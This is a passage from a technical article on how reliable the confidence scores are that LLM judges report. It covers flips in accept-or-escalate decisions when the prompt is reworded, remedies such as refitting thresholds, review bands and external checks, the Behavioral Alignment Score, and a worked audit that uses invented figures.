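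Li, Miao and colleagues also sent each judge 48 examples again, twice with identical instructions and once with reworded ones. Jev changed none of its 96 repeated judgments and four of the 48 reworded ones. Across all 15 language models, the number of changes ranged from 0 of 96 to 8 of 91 for repeats and from 0 to 4 for rewordings. In total, 37 of 1,420 repeated judgments changed (2.6%), compared with 28 of 712 reworded ones (3.9%), and six of the models changed their judgments more often on the repeats than on the rewordings (own arithmetic). Without the repeats, all 28 changes after rewording would have looked like effects of the wording.

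These are changed judgments, not changed confidence scores. A judge can keep its verdict while its confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.7, and the threshold rule uses only the confidence. A rerun of the whole system on 510 pairs comes closer to measuring a flip rate. The decision to accept or escalate stayed the same for 98.6% of them, so about seven pairs flipped with no rewording. The share of escalated pairs rose from 46.3% to 46.5%, or by one pair, so four pairs switched to escalation and three switched to acceptance (own arithmetic).

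Other systems use self-reports more cautiously. In the content moderation system of *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), stated confidence is one of several inputs to a separate model that estimates whether a label is right. The developers derive the threshold from the costs of errors and of human review, and tune it on held-out data. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) adds a stronger model between the first model and a human expert. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that confidence scores that are reliable on a benchmark can become unreliable when the prompt changes, causing a system to commit too early or defer needlessly.

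In all these systems, software applies the threshold. Telling the model the penalty for an error and letting it decide seems to work badly. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and found no significant change in the models' stated confidence or their choices to pass. If a correct answer earns one point, the break-even probability rises from 9% to 99% over that range, so the choices should have changed almost completely. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tries to train models to escalate when the penalties justify it, but comparing stated confidence with a threshold in software needs no training.

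### Freezing the prompt and the model

The simplest remedy for flips is to keep the wording, the response format and the model version the same, so that only random variation remains. For Jev, that variation is small. When Li, Miao and colleagues repeated 100 four-way choices after four days, 99 verdicts matched.

The response format also has to stay fixed. Jev accepts the same yes-or-no question as a choice between two labels or as a statement to rate for truth. Its probabilities for the two forms differed by 0.055 on average, and one of 48 verdicts changed.

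Freezing the prompt doesn't improve a poor confidence score, and it stops working when the provider retires the model. A prompt that suits one model may not suit its successor. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) added an overconfidence warning and a self-debate step to a prompt for model judges. Both additions improved calibration. With them, models that Hsiao classes as post-2025 lost little accuracy, while older models lost a measurable amount. A new model version therefore requires a new threshold, even if the prompt hasn't changed.

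### Fitting the threshold under the prompt in use

The developer can fit the threshold on labeled answers, using the exact prompt the system will use. She can also fit a calibration curve to the scores. In *IDRAAK* (2026), a study of technical requirements, one such method, Platt scaling, reduced calibration errors from as high as 0.464 to below 0.02. That test used only GPT-4o-mini and mostly artificial examples.

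The clearest evidence that a threshold may need refitting when the prompt changes comes from token scores. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set thresholds meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 10%. When they reused a threshold with a new prompt, the error rate was 20.3%. Refitting it to that prompt reduced the error rate to 6.7%. With another template, which used formal wording, the error rate stayed within the limit at 7.8% without refitting. I expect thresholds on self-reported confidence to need refitting at least as much, but this experiment didn't include self-reports.

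With too few labels, a threshold can look good by luck. Salem and colleagues guard against this with an upper confidence bound. For each candidate threshold, they count the errors among accepted answers and calculate the highest true error rate that is plausible given that count. If there are no errors in $n$ accepted answers, the 95% bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which falls below 10% at 29 answers and below 2% only at 149. With one error, it takes 46 answers to bring the bound below 10% (own arithmetic).

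Li, Miao and colleagues apply the same caution to the loss against the stronger judge. For each labeled item, $d_i$ is −1 if only the stronger judge is right, 1 if only the combined system is right and 0 otherwise. A threshold qualifies if

$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n} \ge -0.02$$

where $\bar d$ is the average and $s_d$ the standard deviation. On 100 labeled PPE pairs, the combined system with a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points. The lower bound was −4.3 points, so the rule moved to 0.95. In simulations, thresholds chosen by the average alone lost more than the permitted two points in 40% to 50% of draws. The lower bound cut this to about 5% with 96 labels, and to 0.6% when each benchmark had its own threshold.

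Small samples are less dependable for fitting calibration curves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites a finding that about 50 labeled examples from the new setting recover most of a model's calibration. But when Li, Miao and colleagues fitted one-parameter curves for Jev on 32 to 64 examples per task, the probabilities improved on one benchmark and got worse on two. A developer should check any curve on labels that she didn't use to fit it.

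### Accepting a fixed share

A system can accept the highest-scoring 70% of each batch instead of every answer above a fixed score. Rewording the confidence question then doesn't change which answers are accepted if it shifts the scores but keeps the answers in the same order, though decisions can still change if the order does. The same is true of adjusting the threshold to keep the acceptance rate constant.

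Heaping can prevent a threshold alone from accepting a chosen number of answers. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers score above 95 and 500 score exactly 95. To accept 700 answers, the software has to pick 400 of the 500 tied ones. If it picks at random each time, two runs with identical scores will differ, on average, on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the tied answers, or 160 answers. A fixed tie-breaker, such as a number computed from the text of the question, makes the selection repeatable but doesn't identify which of the tied answers are better.

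Accepting a fixed share of answers also doesn't adjust for how hard the batch is. If only 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, accepting 700 lets through at least 100 errors, while a calibrated threshold would accept fewer answers. The method suits a team with a fixed capacity for checking answers better than a team with a fixed tolerance for errors. There appears to be no published test of whether it reduces flips when the confidence question changes.

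### Averaging several confidence questions

The dependability formula implies that averaging scores from several wordings should reduce the variation specific to each wording. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), several psychology studies have similarly found that the average of two estimates from the same person is more accurate than a single estimate, and one found that averaging two confidence ratings makes them more accurate.

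For language models, the evidence is indirect. *DirEAG* (2026) describes SteerConf, a method that uses prompts to steer confidence up or down and collects an answer and a confidence score from each. Since the model may change its answer between prompts, this doesn't test asking again about the same answer. Nobody seems to have kept the answers fixed, averaged the confidence scores from several wordings, and counted how many decisions still flip.

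The nearest substitute is in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, which averages scores over presentation orders. Averaging two orders helped where the individual scores were unsteady. It raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.817 to 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often reversed its verdict while confident. For Jev, which rarely did, the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.863 to 0.858.

Averaging can harm calibration, though. On 100 questions with four candidate answers, averaging Jev's probabilities over four orderings of the answers raised the ECE from 0.046 to 0.106. Averages lie closer to the middle than the individual scores, so averaging well-calibrated scores can make the result underconfident. A threshold fitted to single scores won't suit the average. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that all the wordings share, such as general overconfidence.

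### Checking answers near the threshold

Instead of a single threshold of 0.8, a system can also use two cut-offs. For example, it might accept answers that score above 0.9, reject those below 0.7 and send the rest to a human or a stronger model. Rewording the confidence question can then move an answer directly from accepted to rejected only if its score shifts by more than 0.2. Smaller shifts may still move an answer into or out of the middle range and so change whether it is checked.

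This works well if unstable answers have middling scores. Jev comes close. Reversing the order of two responses changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, and only three of those had a confidence of at least 0.9. But for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 3 Flash, which write their own probabilities, 70% and 64% of the changed verdicts had an initial confidence of at least 0.9, so a band around 0.8 would have missed most of them.

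The width of the band is hard to choose because reported confidences heap on a few values, so a slightly wider band may take in half of all answers. The check can also fail. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors and repeated the other 15. Li, Miao and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which cheap models repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors, so a second opinion from a similar model catches fewer errors than one would expect from its accuracy.

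### Looking outside the model

An outside source provides evidence that no confidence question can elicit. When Li, Miao and colleagues gave three judges a document and a summary of it, the judges agreed with the existing labels on false claims about 69% of the time. When the judges assessed general responses without a document, they agreed only 54% to 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, yet their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. Threshold rules are of very little use with scores like these. The two sets of texts also differ in other ways, so the gap in agreement doesn't isolate the effect of having a source.

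Sources can also be wrong. The researchers reviewed by hand 26 short factual answers that both Jev and GPT-6 seemed to be wrong about, and in 24 cases the evidence didn't support the benchmark's label. Other claims have no convenient source, so the system still needs a rule for them. Meyer and colleagues, for example, couldn't settle 12 of 100 biographical claims from Wikipedia.

Unlike the other remedies here, this one can prevent a reworded confidence question from changing the decision, as long as the check runs on every answer and its result determines the decision. If the check runs only on answers below a confidence threshold, rewording can still change which answers are checked.

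### Reasoning before reporting

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested six models that reason at length before answering, along with their non-reasoning counterparts, on six question sets. The reasoning model did better on every measure in the study in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for its counterpart Qwen2.5, although their accuracy was nearly equal.

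To find out which part of the reasoning helps, the researchers edited R1-Distill-Qwen's text and asked again for an answer and a confidence score:

| Reasoning text on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
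| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Thinking about the question, including the alternatives to the chosen answer, seems to matter more for calibration than thinking about confidence. This may explain why Tian and colleagues found no benefit from step-by-step prompting in 2023, when models rarely reconsidered an answer. In the newer study, ordinary models also became no better calibrated as their reasoning went on, but they did improve after seeing three examples of the slower style of reasoning.

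The printed figures for QwQ and for Qwen3 with reasoning are identical on every question set, so one model's figures were probably copied from the other's, and the count of 33 includes both. The exceptions all concern AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Forcing the models to reason for longer didn't reliably help, and even the reasoning models seldom reported confidence below 55%.

Yoon and colleagues got similar average results with several confidence formats, but they don't report whether reasoning reduces flips on fixed answers. Reasoning could increase them, since each new call may produce a different line of reasoning and a different score. This is the most useful of the missing tests because many current models reason by default.

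### Scoring confidence by its decisions

A developer comparing these remedies needs a measure that rewards good decisions. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes one, the Behavioral Alignment Score. It uses the same payoffs as the earlier calculation of flip costs, so at a threshold of $t$, accepting a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points.

Instead of picking one threshold, the score averages over all of them from 0 to 1. A rule accepts an answer with confidence $s$ at every threshold up to $s$, so a correct answer earns $s$ and a wrong one earns

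$$-\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s)$$

A wrong answer loses 0.32 points at a confidence of 0.6, 1.40 at 0.9 and 3.62 at 0.99. A model that always passes scores zero. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a given probability of being correct, the expected score is highest when the reported confidence equals that probability.

BAS can differ between models that have similar ECE and AURC. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (68.1% and 68.8%) and AURC (0.75 and 0.74). Llama's BAS was lower (−2.97, compared with −1.26 for Mistral) because it gave more of its wrong answers a confidence near 100%.

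Asking for three candidate answers with probabilities improved all five models that the researchers tested this way, and raised Llama's score to −0.25. But every score stayed below zero, so someone who spread her trust evenly over all thresholds would still have done better by ignoring the models. Fitting a calibration curve removed the losses. The last column of this table adds a comparison that the paper doesn't make, the score for reporting the model's average accuracy on every question (own arithmetic):

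| Model | Accuracy | BAS before calibration | BAS after | Constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.9% | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.0% | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6% | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The calibrated scores were about as useful as giving every answer the same score. Calibration stopped the models from doing harm on these questions, but their reported confidence did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and calibration couldn't fix that.

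BAS has a practical weakness when reports heap on round numbers such as 100%. A wrong answer at exactly 100% scores minus infinity, so the software has to cap confidence below that. The same answer loses 3.6 points with a cap of 0.99 and 8.2 with a cap of 0.9999. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses the measure, notes that one near-certain error can dominate the result. BAS also averages over thresholds that a developer may never use. If she knows her penalty for a wrong answer, she can add up the points at her own threshold instead.

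### A worked flip audit

An audit can show how often an edit to the prompt would change decisions in a particular system, which none of these measures does. The example below uses invented results for 500 recorded answers, a threshold of 0.8 and a penalty of 4 points for accepting a wrong answer.

1. Draw the answers at random from normal use and record them, along with the model version and the other details in the earlier reporting checklist.
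2. Write two alternatives to the current confidence question. They should ask for the same probability in the same response format, and show the answer in the same place.
3. Send all three questions about every answer, twice each, as separate calls that return new replies. That takes 3,000 calls.
4. Apply the threshold and list every answer whose decision differs from the first run of the current question.
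5. Have someone check whether the listed answers are correct, without seeing which way they flipped.

The last step requires labels only for the answers that flip, because the others earn the same points under both questions.

| Compared with the first run | Accepted, now rejected | Rejected, now accepted | Flips | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current question again | 4 correct, 1 wrong | 4 correct, 1 wrong | 10 (2.0%) | 0 |
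| Alternative 1 | 18 correct, 4 wrong | 5 correct, 3 wrong | 30 (6.0%) | −9 |
| Alternative 2 | 6 correct, 9 wrong | 8 correct, 2 wrong | 25 (5.0%) | +30 |

For alternative 1, rejecting 18 more correct answers loses 18 points, and rejecting four more wrong ones saves 16. Accepting five more correct answers gains 5 points, and accepting three more wrong ones loses 12. The net change from all four is −9 points. Alternative 2 changes almost as many decisions, but most of the changes are rejections of wrong answers that were accepted with the current question.

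The repeats show that about 2 points of each flip rate would have occurred without a change in wording, which leaves 4 points attributable to the first alternative and 3 to the second. The second run of each alternative shows whether its results vary more between runs than those of the current wording.

The required number of answers depends on the precision the developer wants. For an expected flip rate $p$ and a 95% margin of error $E$,

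$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.02^2} \approx 456$$

Measuring a flip rate of 5% to within 2 percentage points therefore takes about 456 answers. With 99 answers, as Meyer and colleagues used, the margin is 4.3 points. The formula is approximate for small rates, and a Wilson interval for 23 flips in 456 answers runs from 3.4% to 7.5%. Several answers about the same document give less information than the same number of unrelated answers.

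Separating the effect of wording from random variation takes more answers. If 6% of answers flip under a new wording and 2% flip when the original wording is repeated, and no answer flips in both comparisons, measuring the 4-point difference to within 2 points takes about 750 answers. If some answers flip in both, fewer are needed.

The change in points is even less certain, because a few wrong answers account for most of it. In the example, the 95% margin for alternative 1 is about 23 points, so its loss of 9 could easily be due to chance. Alternative 2's gain of 30 is only slightly larger than its margin of about 27. Before switching to alternative 2, the developer should compare it with the current question on new answers, using a threshold fitted to each question, because the current question might do equally well with a stricter threshold.
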